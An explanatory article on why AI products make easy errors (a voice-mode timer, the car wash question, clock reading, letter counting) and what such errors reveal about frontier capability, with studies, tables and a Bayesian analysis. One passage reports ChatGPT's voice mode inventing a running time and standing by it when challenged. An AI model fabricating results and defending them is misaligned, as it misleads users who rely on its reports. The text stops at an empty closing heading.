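# Everyday AI Errors and Judgments of Frontier AI Capability

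## Consumer failures, frontier systems and uneven skill

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have different strengths and weaknesses from people. A product used by millions can fail at a task a child can do, while another AI system helps settle a question that specialists had been unable to answer for generations. Two events from 2026 show how wide this range is.

By mid-April, a clip had gone viral on TikTok in which a user called Husk asked the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT to time him running a mile. About five seconds later he said he was back, and ChatGPT gave him a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds, according to Business Report's *ChatGPT’s Timer Limitation* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* reports that when an interviewer showed the clip to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he called the problem "a known issue" and guessed that such a thing might work well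 in another year. He explained that the voice model has no tool for starting a timer.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of their members had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had passed it.

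The voice mode and Claude come from different companies, but the same contrast exists within OpenAI, which makes the voice mode. In May, a month after the timer clip, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open since 1946, The Decoder reported. Viewers of the clip may learn nothing from it about the strongest AI systems or what those systems will do in a few years, but they may learn a good deal if the made-up running time comes from a weakness that all systems of this type share.

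### Terms

A *consumer failure* is an error that an AI product, such as a chatbot, voice assistant or search summary, makes in ordinary public use. The failures that spread are mostly *easy errors*, meaning errors on tasks that most people find easy. Examples include inventing a running time and advising someone to walk to the car wash without their car.

The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given date, including those that only paying customers can use and those that companies have not released. Most people use other systems. Their *product tier* (free, paid, voice, agent) determines which model answers and how much computing time it uses. Altman spoke of "that voice model" and of adding intelligence to the voice models later, which suggests that the product in the clip was some way behind the frontier even in April 2026. Products also change while clips keep circulating. *OpenAI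 debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI put its newest voice capabilities into the ChatGPT desktop app in July. That update may not have fixed the timer, but the clip shows only how one product behaved in one month.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with one another and with people. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes the problems with benchmarks. Scores rise until a test no longer separates the models, test questions leak into training data, and some questions are invalid. A high score also may not carry over to practical use.

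What a model achieves depends heavily on *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools and computing time used to bring out its abilities. According to press coverage cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most of the several hundred mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt each. *Peak performance* is the best a system achieves on a task under good elicitation, and *reliability* is how consistently it succeeds when given the same or a similar task again.

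A model can perform very well at its best and still be unreliable. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. Given ten attempts and an automatic checker that picks out a correct answer, it will succeed 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰). But a user who needs ten correct answers in a row will get them about once in a thousand tries (0.5¹⁰). Research mathematics with a proof checker is close to the first case, since one valid proof is enough and failed attempts use only computing time. A person who wants a stopwatch is closer to the second case and needs it to work every time.

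Average scores can hide uneven skill. Stanford HAI found that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, still failed roughly one in three attempts on structured benchmarks in 2025. An agent could get that result by always failing the same third of the tasks or by failing every task a third of the time, and the two cases would call for quite different precautions.

### Uneven skill and its history

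Long before chatbots, people noticed that different things are hard for machines and for humans. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at board games but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and walking feel effortless to people because natural selection refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels like work because it evolved recently. The observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

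*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from Moravec to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Arithmetic is neither perception nor movement, and computers had done it flawlessly for decades, so Moravec's explanation, based on how long ago a skill evolved, does not account for what makes a task hard for a language model.

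Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave the pattern its current name in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They use "frontier" to mean the boundary around what a given AI system does well, which differs from the use above. The boundary is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it, even within one piece of work.

Their experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered at the end of April 2023. Every consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. About half of the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a niche market and plan its launch, in 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do, according to pretests. The other 373 had to advise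 a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet for this case looked complete, but the accompanying interview notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers chose the case so that a consultant who just pasted the materials into GPT-4 would get the wrong answer.

The journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which appeared in March 2026, gives these results:

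| Group | Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | Shoe tasks: share completed | Brand case: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.4 | 82% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 | 91% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 with prompting guide | 5.9 | 93% | 60% |

Consultants using GPT-4 also finished the shoe tasks about 25% faster. On the brand case, the two AI groups were correct less often than the consultants without AI, by an average of 19 percentage points, and the consultants with the prompting guide scored lowest. Their recommendations were nonetheless rated more coherent (7.3, against 5.9 for the consultants without AI).

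The study tested GPT-4, an older model, so its results don't show which tasks defeat a system of late 2026. They are limited even as evidence about GPT-4. The study measured people working with the model, so part of the drop on the brand case reflects how readily they trusted its output. The brand case was also a single task, chosen because GPT-4 would struggle with it. It can show that a gap exists and that professionals fail to see it, but not how common such gaps are.

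The weak spots have changed since then. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) wrote in September 2026, "Three years ago, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers." They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students, in 2025, Litt added, and now resolve major open questions. But their skills are still uneven. Stanford HAI contrasts the 2025 Olympiad gold with a test of reading analog clocks, on which the best model got 50.1% right and people got 90.1%.

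All such comparisons measure AI against people. Morris and colleagues note that no one is equally good at everything, so they compare a model with the average of many people and call it jagged only where its pattern of strengths differs from theirs. A system that beat people by the same margin at every task would score as perfectly smooth on their jaggedness index, which expresses the spread as a single number. Compared with a pocket calculator, a professor who needs paper to multiply two seven-digit numbers would look very jagged. Calling an error "easy" therefore means that people find the task easy, but it may still be hard for a machine that developed differently.

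### The frontier in December 2026

The record is clearest in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by the start of December, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. A few years earlier, djbinder recalls, people were mocking the strongest models because they could not multiply numbers consistently. The most famous of the solved problems is the Riemann hypothesis. In July a model settled a question that had been open since 1939, as *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported, and in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Few of the results OpenAI published in October were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by patient search. *On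 mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts them in only 78, or 21%, of the 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. It described 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed, and it withdrew three proofs within days. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. So a model that solves more open problems in one release than most mathematics departments do in years still fails on the large majority of those it tries. People don't make videos of these failures, because nobody else had solved the problems either.

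### From an error to a forecast

A botched timer can affect what someone expects of AI in 2035 only through several steps, each of which can go wrong separately.

Altman attributes the timer failure to a missing tool, which is a matter of how OpenAI assembled one product. Landymore fairly objects in *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue* that a missing tool explains why the app could not keep time, but not why it made up a time and then stood by it when Husk gave it a chance to back down. The second failure may well have a cause that other products share.

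Someone then has to notice the error and share it, and the errors people share are far from a random sample. Husk looks for failures deliberately. Sandlin (2026), in *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content*, recommends Husk's conversations with the chatbot as lunch-break comedy, and few people would watch it add correctly for entertainment. The number of clips in circulation is therefore weak evidence of how often the products fail.

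Business Report and Gizmodo drew different conclusions from the timer clip. Business Report took it to show that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to lie. Gizmodo also cited models that misread pictures of clocks or draw clocks badly, and suggested that AI models in general cannot handle something about numbers and time. Both conclusions go well beyond the explanation that ChatGPT lacked a timer tool, and the clip alone is not enough to decide between them.

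The last step is a forecast. Bored Panda's *AI Is Not Doing So Well And Here Are 57 Hilarious Examples* describes an online forum where people share screenshots of AI errors so bad that "they don't believe it's taking over the world anytime soon". That sentence contains the whole chain of reasoning, but an entertainment site's description of a forum is poor evidence of what its members believe. Some forecasts certainly were too slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before Alpöge's proof, forecasters still expected the hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. This doesn't link the error to viral clips, since people who had never seen a chatbot miscount anything could have been just as wrong.

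## Why capable AI systems make easy errors

When a capable AI system makes a mistake on an easy task, the cause may be an old model behind a popular product, the form in which the question reaches the model, or a weakness that the strongest systems share. Readers can rarely tell which from a screenshot. This section discusses six causes separately, although several may act at once. The timer clip, for example, probably involved both a missing tool and an aging model.

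### An old or small model behind the product

In April 2026, the month the timer clip spread, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, wrote about a growing gap in how people understand AI's abilities. He attributed the gap to which products people use and what they use them for. He wrote that OpenAI's voice mode will "fumble the dumbest questions" in Instagram videos, while Codex, the company's top paid programming tool, can work for an hour and restructure a whole code base.

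Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the post and added that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. At the time, voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, which Willison took as a sign of the GPT-4o generation that OpenAI launched in May 2024. Models sometimes misreport their cutoff, so the answer alone is weak evidence, but it fits Altman's remark about adding intelligence to the voice models later. Willison notes that people expect the smartest AI to be the one they can talk to. OpenAI's July update may have narrowed the gap since he wrote.

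Text products differ in the same way, partly because many have a "thinking" setting, which makes the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In May 2026, for *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks asked consumer chat apps whether someone with a dirty car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in identical words. With thinking on, all except GPT-5.4 recommended driving. The identical wording suggests that choosing among the four menu options made no difference while thinking was off. xAI's chatbot, Grok, got the question wrong after two seconds in its default mode, but right in the two modes that a user has to select.

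Most of these settings were tested only once, so any one result could be luck. The defaults also change without the user doing anything. In late April, the French company Mistral replaced the model in its chat app. The old model had answered the question correctly in two of three modes, and the new one did so in none.

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports how accurately four chat products could tell which way each of 61 symbols pointed on the same eye charts. In fast mode, GPT got 97.0% right, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. In thinking mode, Grok rose to 96.6%, while GPT fell to 93.3%. Through its programming interface, Claude scored 98.6% with a full prompt and 50.1% with a shortened one. Someone who had tried only Gemini's fast mode could reasonably have concluded that AI cannot read an eye chart, even though GPT read the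 same charts almost perfectly.

If an error disappears when someone asks the company's best model the same question at a high setting, it is a defect of the cheaper product and is almost no evidence about frontier capability.

### Words reach the model as tokens

For a while, people liked to expose chatbots' errors by asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Many chatbots answered two instead of three, and the mistake has a lot to do with how text enters a language model.

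Before the model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, called *tokens*, and replaces each one with an ID number. A common word may be one token and a rarer word several. A tokenizer might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", in which case the model receives three numbers. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the piece contains two r's. A person can count the letters by looking at them, but a model must have learned the spelling from training texts that spell words out, and then recall it.

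Tokenization causes similar problems with long numbers. If a tokenizer splits two numbers into chunks of different lengths, their digits no longer line up in columns, which probably contributed to GPT-3's unreliable arithmetic.

A model can easily avoid the problem by writing the word out letter by letter, so that each letter becomes its own token, and then counting. It can also write and run a one-line program that counts the letters. A wrong answer therefore shows that the model did not use a method it had available, which is a real fault, but a much smaller one than being unable to count. The strongest models still read tokens, so they can make similar errors with unfamiliar words. A correct answer about "strawberry" is now little evidence that a model can count letters, because the question is so famous that its answer appears in many places in the training data.

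### Weak perception

Errors in reading images are harder to work around, because extra reasoning does not help much if the model has misread the image. Analog clocks are the best-documented case.

The clock comparison in the AI Index uses ClockBench, a test with 720 questions about 180 clock designs. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model has to report the time shown, or notice that the hands are in an impossible position, and then do tasks such as adding minutes or converting between time zones. The designers keep the full set private so that it doesn't leak into training data.

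AI models' scores on reading clocks have risen quickly but remain far below people's. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that the best model scored 13.3% in 2025. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored about 50%, the top score in the AI Index. According to Stanford HAI, when people misread a clock, their median error is three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one hour to three. Errors of that size suggest that models mix up the hands, whereas people slightly misjudge an angle.

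More reasoning did not clearly help models read clocks. On an older ClockBench leaderboard, the chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8%, while the versions that reason longest, GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Pro, scored 11.1% each. Training on clocks helped only partly. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers trained models further on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at familiar styles but not at distorted dials or thinner hands. When they confused the two hands, they also became worse at judging where a hand pointed.

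A newer figure comes indirectly from *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), published in November. Its subject is a method for drawing clocks, but its authors needed something to read the results and used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a small program trained only to read clocks. The share of readings that matched the time the researchers had asked for was:

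| Reader | Quarter hours | Odd minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Dedicated clock reader | 77.7% | 77.6% |

"Odd minutes" are those that are not a multiple of five. Some of the clocks showed the wrong time, so these numbers understate how well the models read clocks. But if the dedicated reader's matches are sound, at least 77.6% of the odd-minute clocks were drawn correctly, and GPT-5.6 read at most about 65% of those correctly (50.7 ÷ 77.6). It did much better on quarter hours, where the hands take familiar positions. The prompt told both models to reply with only the time and capped the length of the reply, so better elicitation might raise their scores.

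Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reached a similar conclusion in June. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 consistently solved many image problems that the previous year's best models had failed, but their geometric reasoning was still only about as good as a young child's. The article says many people in the industry assume that enough data and computing power will produce a truly general intelligence. It argues that if models become far better at mathematics and code but only slightly better at seeing, that is evidence against the assumption. Some products read the eye-chart symbols almost perfectly, however, so perception is evidently not a single skill that a model either has or lacks.

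A misread clock is evidence about the frontier, because the best models still misread clocks. It bears mainly on tasks that involve precise seeing.

### A salient cue and an unstated condition

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. The short distance is a conspicuous cue that favors walking, but he has to drive because the car must be at the car wash, which he left unstated.

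Within days, Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one gateway, put the question to 53 of them. According to Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, each model received only the question and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 models correctly chose driving. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 were right between one and eight times, and 33 were never right. The usual reason for walking was that 50 meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel. One answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through an automatic wash but still chose walking.

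Opper also had a survey firm ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better.

The test has several weaknesses. Opper ran every model at its default settings, which for some means little or no reasoning. The forced choice ruled out clarifying questions and qualified answers. The human respondents had two buttons and, as Wunderlich puts it, "no time to think", so the 71.5% figure reflects quick taps on a screen and probably not the choices of people planning to wash a car. Opper also sells "context engineering", the remedy its article recommends. These weaknesses don't make the counts wrong, but the counts cover only one question under one set of conditions.

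The five perfect scorers range from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading models at the time, to Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and old one. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay said that the models that fail are typically smaller or have thinking switched off. That is true of many of them, but Flash Lite is small and got a perfect score, and GPT-5.4 failed in the chat app even with thinking on. Performance on one easy task also doesn't predict performance on another. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed the car wash question but read only 8.9% of the ClockBench clocks correctly, while GPT-5.4 had the best clock score.

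#### Do the models lack the knowledge?

A model that can explain how an engine works probably knows that washing a car requires the car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested this by changing the instructions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 received before the question. Jo ran each version 20 times, with the car wash 100 meters away. The structured reasoning prompt told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

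| Instructions before the question | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| "Expert advisor" role | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user and the parked car | 30% |
| Role and structured reasoning | 85% |
| Role, structured reasoning and facts | 95% |
| All of these plus further background on the situation | 100% |

Making the model write down the goal helped more than telling it where the car was. In all 17 successful runs with the structured prompt alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it made the person the subject. Once the model has written that the car must get there, that sentence is part of the context for everything it generates next. The model also had the relevant knowledge without the prompt. When Jo followed a wrong answer by asking how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model with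 no added prompt corrected itself in 95% of cases, although that question strongly hints at the answer.

Two weeks later Jo published a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), which qualified the result. On the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the structured prompt scored 100 out of 100. When Jo placed the same reasoning steps inside an interview-coaching app's real instructions, which were more than 60 lines long, the score fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer first and reason afterward. In one trial the model first recommended walking, then went through the four steps, identified that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo also withdrew the suggestion that the first study had validated the app's design. The follow-up did not test Sonnet 4.6 without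 instructions, so it does not show whether the newer model needed the structured prompt to answer correctly.

Both studies have a bigger weakness than their small samples. Jo only asked a question whose right answer is "drive", so a prompt could raise the score by making the model account for the car, or just by making it more likely to recommend driving.

#### Separating reasoning from habit

To study this problem, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, first took seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect. They measured how strongly each model preferred "walk" to "drive" for trips of 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both to a car wash and to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. A model that understood that the car had to be at the car wash would choose "drive" at every distance. Instead, the models' preferences changed with distance in much the same way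 for both destinations, and needing the car shifted them toward driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly mainly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away.

They then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ in a single fact, such as whether the thing to be carried home is a couch or a lamp, and had people confirm that the change reverses the sensible answer. A model's *selectivity* is

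S = p(A) − p(R),

where p(A) is how often it takes the more cumbersome option (driving, say) when the hidden condition applies, and p(R) is how often it does so after the researchers have removed the condition. A model that always drives gets p(A) = 1 and p(R) = 1, so its selectivity is zero, although a test like Opper's would give it full marks.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect p(A) of 1.00, but it chose the cumbersome option in 18% of cases where nothing required it. The figures were 0.92 and 31% for GPT-5.4, and 0.96 and 10% for the human raters. Only one of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was more selective than the raters. The human result looks somewhat better than it should because the same ratings were used to select the test questions.

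The stronger models usually notice a hidden condition, and their more common mistake is to act on one that isn't there. The exception is the car wash type of question, in which some object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 chose correctly on only 47% of these. The ten models were right 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car.

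Prompting helped much less here than one would expect from Jo's numbers. Li and colleagues tried three reasoning instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations made a model reliably more selective, by four percentage points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first did not change its p(A) and made it more cautious when no condition applied. Li and colleagues did not test Jo's prompt, and Jo's finding about how the model phrased the task suggests that some reasoning took place. But the 85% probably overstates how much the prompt improved the model's judgment.

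#### Newer models

The original question is no longer useful as a test. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, told IBM's magazine that people can no longer reproduce the failure because the example is all over Reddit and has "been learned." In a later vote that Opper ran among AI models, several chose to take the car, and one cited the published results of the car wash test in support.

Models still get some new questions of this kind wrong. Li and colleagues tested models as they stood in July 2026. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built the SaliTrap question set by selecting questions that made models fail. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The most recent models in these tests date from around the time of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which have since had successors. The weakness was clearly present near the frontier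 in mid-2026, but it may have shrunk since.

### Training on tasks with checkable answers

In the post that Willison quotes, Karpathy also gives two reasons why progress is so uneven. First, companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that a program can score. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Unit tests show whether code runs correctly, and a proof checker shows whether a proof is valid, so a company can score millions of attempts without involving a person. Nobody has an equally cheap and dependable way to score an essay or advice about errands. Second, businesses pay well for programming, so the companies put most of their effort there.

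Li and colleagues found an example of how hard it is to score everyday advice when they had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their paired questions. When the model was given only the question and the correct answer, it agreed with the true result in all 480 cases. When it was also told which hidden condition the pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where the condition did not apply. A company that used such a grader in training would teach its model to answer as if the condition always applied.

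Checkability cannot be the whole explanation, though. A computer can draw a million clocks and label each with the exact time, and letter counts are even easier to verify, yet models have been poor at both reading clocks and counting letters. For clocks, Karpathy's commercial reason fits better, since few customers will pay for a model that reads them. A small program trained only to read clocks beat GPT-5.6 at the task, which also fits his reason. But his account is an informed observer's explanation, and no experiment described above isolates the effect.

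If he is right, this cause of errors will persist as models get stronger. Each round of training on code and mathematics could widen the gap between those skills and the ones nobody scores, at least until companies find a way to score the others or decide that they matter. An error in everyday advice would then be poor evidence of how well the same model writes software.

### Chance

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then normally draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. The answers vary less when the model strongly favors one of them. Li and colleagues measure this preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of "walk" against "drive". Among the six models that failed their car wash questions, the averages ran from 2.2 to 13.8. If those two words were the only options, a model with a score of 2.2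 would sometimes look competent, because it would answer "drive" about once for every nine answers of "walk" (e^2.2 ≈ 9), while a model with a score of 13.8 would answer "drive" only about once in a million tries.

Opper's repeated runs show the effect. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single try and then wrong ten times in a row. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten. Repetition changed which models looked good, but the overall share of correct answers hardly moved, from 21% (11 of 53) to 20% (106 of 530). Wunderlich nevertheless writes that the results got worse with repetition. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy, since a model that is right 74% of the time will get all ten right in about one of every 20 sets of ten.

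GPT-5 was right in seven runs out of ten, a success rate that a single video clip can't show. At that rate, someone hoping to film a failure has about a two-in-three chance of getting one within three tries, and someone defending the model has an even better chance of filming a success.

Small changes in a test can affect the result as much as chance does. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly in only one of ten runs in Opper's test. In Li and colleagues' test, which placed the car wash 100 meters away and used a different answer format, it leaned toward driving, the correct answer, on all six phrasings.

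Chance, however, does not explain most easy errors. If random variation had driven the errors in the paired questions, some models would have reversed the answers, recommending driving when walking was correct and walking when driving was correct. Li and colleagues found this in one case out of 1,000, based on each model's most frequent answer.

### Which causes persist at the frontier

Anyone who sees an easy error can run a few tests to narrow down its cause. Running the same question several times shows whether the error was a fluke. Switching to the company's best model with thinking turned on tests whether a weak product tier was the cause. If the error involves the letters in a word, asking the model to spell the word out letter by letter tests whether tokenization was the cause. If the error persists, changing the one fact that makes the answer right, as with the couch and the lamp,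 shows whether the model is using that fact or giving its usual answer regardless.

| Cause | Example | What the error says about the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Old or small model, or thinking off | ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026 | Little, since the company's best model may not make it |
| Tokens hide letters | Counting the r's in "strawberry" | Little, since spelling the word out or running code avoids it |
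| Chance, in a single answer | GPT-5 on the car wash question | Little about peak performance, though a failure rate over many runs measures reliability |
| Weak perception | Analog clocks | Persists: GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 still misread many clocks |
| Salient cue overrides an unstated condition | Walking to the car wash | Persisted in mid-2026, mainly where an object has to be at the destination |
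| Training on checkable tasks | Strong at proofs and code, weaker at everyday advice | Persists, and may widen the gap between skills |

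## Whether easy errors predict performance on hard tasks

In Jo's car wash trials, changing the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 0% to 100%. Someone who had seen only the failures would have wrongly concluded that the model could not produce the right answer. A system can do a task if it succeeds under some fair set of conditions. One success can be enough to show this, but after a failure the system might still succeed with a different prompt, different settings or another attempt.

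Repeating a failed test ten times does not rule out bad luck. A model that scores 0/10 could still have a success rate of about a quarter, which would be plenty in mathematics if a proof checker can pick out the correct attempts.

### Limits on what a success shows

A model may solve a problem because the answer leaked into its training data, so success doesn't always show ability. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and far worse on later ones.

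A model can also answer correctly by luck, especially when a question has only two answers. Random guessing would get the car wash question right half the time, but would get it right ten times in a row only once in 1,024 sets, so the five models with perfect scores in Opper's test were not guessing. However, a model with a fixed preference for driving would also have scored perfectly.

A model can also be right for a bad reason. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro both recommended driving on the first try. Their argument, according to Wunderlich, was that walking 50 meters pollutes more than driving because it takes energy to produce the food that replaces the calories burned. Sonar repeated this argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk. Mitchell gives a more serious example from 2018, in which a neural network classified photographs of skin lesions accurately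 in part because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler.

Finally, a success may not carry over to a slightly different task. Mitchell describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant facts to school arithmetic problems. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit small. The small ones still count, so the answer is 190. Every model tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Those models are now old, but Jo's second study found a similar loss in a newer one, when the prompt that had worked perfectly alone mostly failed inside Jo's longer app instructions.

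These objections are strongest for short questions with few possible answers. They hardly apply to a proof of an open problem, since there was no answer to leak and nobody produces 17 million lines of valid Lean by guessing. It is unclear how much of the success in proving the Riemann hypothesis belongs to Claude, because Alpöge guided the work for months. The proof demonstrates what the model can do under the fair but demanding condition of working with an expert.

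### What one car wash answer is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on how far an error should move someone's opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation should not change the odds.

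Opper's counts can be used to estimate the ratio for the hypothesis that the model behind a car wash answer was among the strongest public models of February 2026. This requires a measure of strength that does not depend on the car wash question. One such measure is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which at the time combined ten evaluations of agent work, programming, scientific reasoning and general skills. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the index at its release in January 2026 with 50 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. Two newer models in Opper's test had also reached that range, Claude Opus 4.6 with 53 (*GLM-5 Scales Up*) and GLM-5 with 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

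With a cut-off of 48 points, these five models form the frontier group, and the remaining 48 models form the other. On Opper's first run they answered as follows:

| Group | Walk (wrong) | Drive (right) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Other | 40 | 8 | 48 |

Frontier models gave the wrong answer, to walk, in 2 of 5 cases (0.40), and other models gave it in 40 of 48 (0.83). The likelihood ratio for a wrong answer is therefore 0.40 ÷ 0.83 = 0.48. If an unidentified model starts with a 50% probability of being a frontier model, a wrong answer lowers that probability to about 32%. A right answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.17 = 3.6, which raises the probability to 78%.

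A right answer multiplied the odds by 3.6, while a wrong one divided them by only 2.1. The wrong answer was weaker evidence because 42 of the 53 models gave it, so it did little to distinguish weak models from strong ones. An easy error is strong evidence of a weak system only if strong systems hardly ever make it. If only one frontier model in 50 had recommended walking, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.024, and one wrong answer would have cut the probability from 50% to about 2%.

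The estimate is rough because the group has only five models. GLM-5 answered correctly on the first run but failed two of the next ten. If it had failed the first run, the ratio would have been 0.72. If GPT-5.2 had passed, the ratio would have been 0.24. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 1.4, which includes 1, so the counts are compatible with a wrong answer being no evidence at all. Moving Kimi K2.5, which had 47 points, into the frontier group changes the ratio to 0.39.

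The repeated runs give a similar result. Frontier models got 22 of 50 answers wrong and the other models got 402 of 480 wrong, so the ratio of their error rates was 0.53. Multiplying that ratio by itself ten times for a model that failed ten times would be wrong, because a model's answers to the same question tend to agree. Counting models instead of answers avoids this problem. Two of the five frontier models never got the question right, compared with 31 of the other 48. That ratio is 0.62, so ten failures by one model on the question were no stronger evidence than one failure.

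The index scores for the leading models come from settings that let them reason at length, while Opper used each model's default settings. GPT-5.2 later passed chorrocks's version of the question in the chat app with thinking on. If Opper had used the same settings as the index, the frontier group would probably have failed less often, and a wrong answer would have been more informative.

The question was a poor way to rank models. The small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had a perfect score, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had topped the index a month earlier, scored 0/10. Anyone who used the question to choose a model for difficult work would have rejected two of the best available.

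The likelihood ratio of the clip also depends on the hypothesis. For the hypothesis that some AI system will soon prove a major theorem, the ratio is close to 1, because an outdated voice model with no timer would have invented Husk's running time whether or not such a system was near.

### From one question to many

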